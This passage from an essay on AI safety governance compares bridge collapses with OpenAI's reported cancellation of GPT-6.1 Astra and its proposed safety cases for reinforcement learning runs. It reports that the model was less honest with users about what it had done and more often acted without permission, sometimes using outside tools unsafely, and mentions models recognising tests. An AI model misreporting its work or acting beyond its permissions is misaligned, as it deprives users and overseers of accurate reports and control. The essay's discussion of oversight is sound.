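Mowshowitz would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. That would give investigators more cases to learn from, much as hearing that the painters tied down their paint pots would have helped Bouch.

OpenAI acted on a different kind of warning on 28 September, when it cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that, compared with GPT-6 Astra, the model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often went ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become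 less "lazy" about hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

The decision is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a release because of a bad test result, whereas Cooper accepted the extra weight at Quebec and let the work go on. The decision is weaker evidence about unknown dangers, because OpenAI already had tests for both faults. It also shows that a short trend can be unreliable. GPT-6 Astra had done better than its predecessor on most safety tests, and anyone who expected the next version to continue that improvement would have been wrong. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further, so Bowman's warning about repeated attempts applies to the resulting model.

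### Safety cases

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

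The guidelines cover the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring around it. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that would block a run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment. Yang (2026) reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review each case, and that any of them should be able to veto the run. All of them work for the developer. By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

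Of these collapses, the Quebec Bridge's is the one a safety case would most likely have prevented. The designers would have had to show that the steel weighed no more than they had assumed, and the finished drawings would have shown that it weighed more. A safety case for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge could have been complete by the standards of 1940 without mentioning twisting. Mowshowitz has a similar worry about OpenAI's guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he calls them a good list but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced system safe.

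A safety case could address part of this problem by stating the range over which each of its methods has been tested and how far the new system falls outside that range. For Tacoma, it would have recorded how much lighter and shallower the deck was than those of earlier long bridges, and a reviewer could have asked for a wind-tunnel test for that reason alone.
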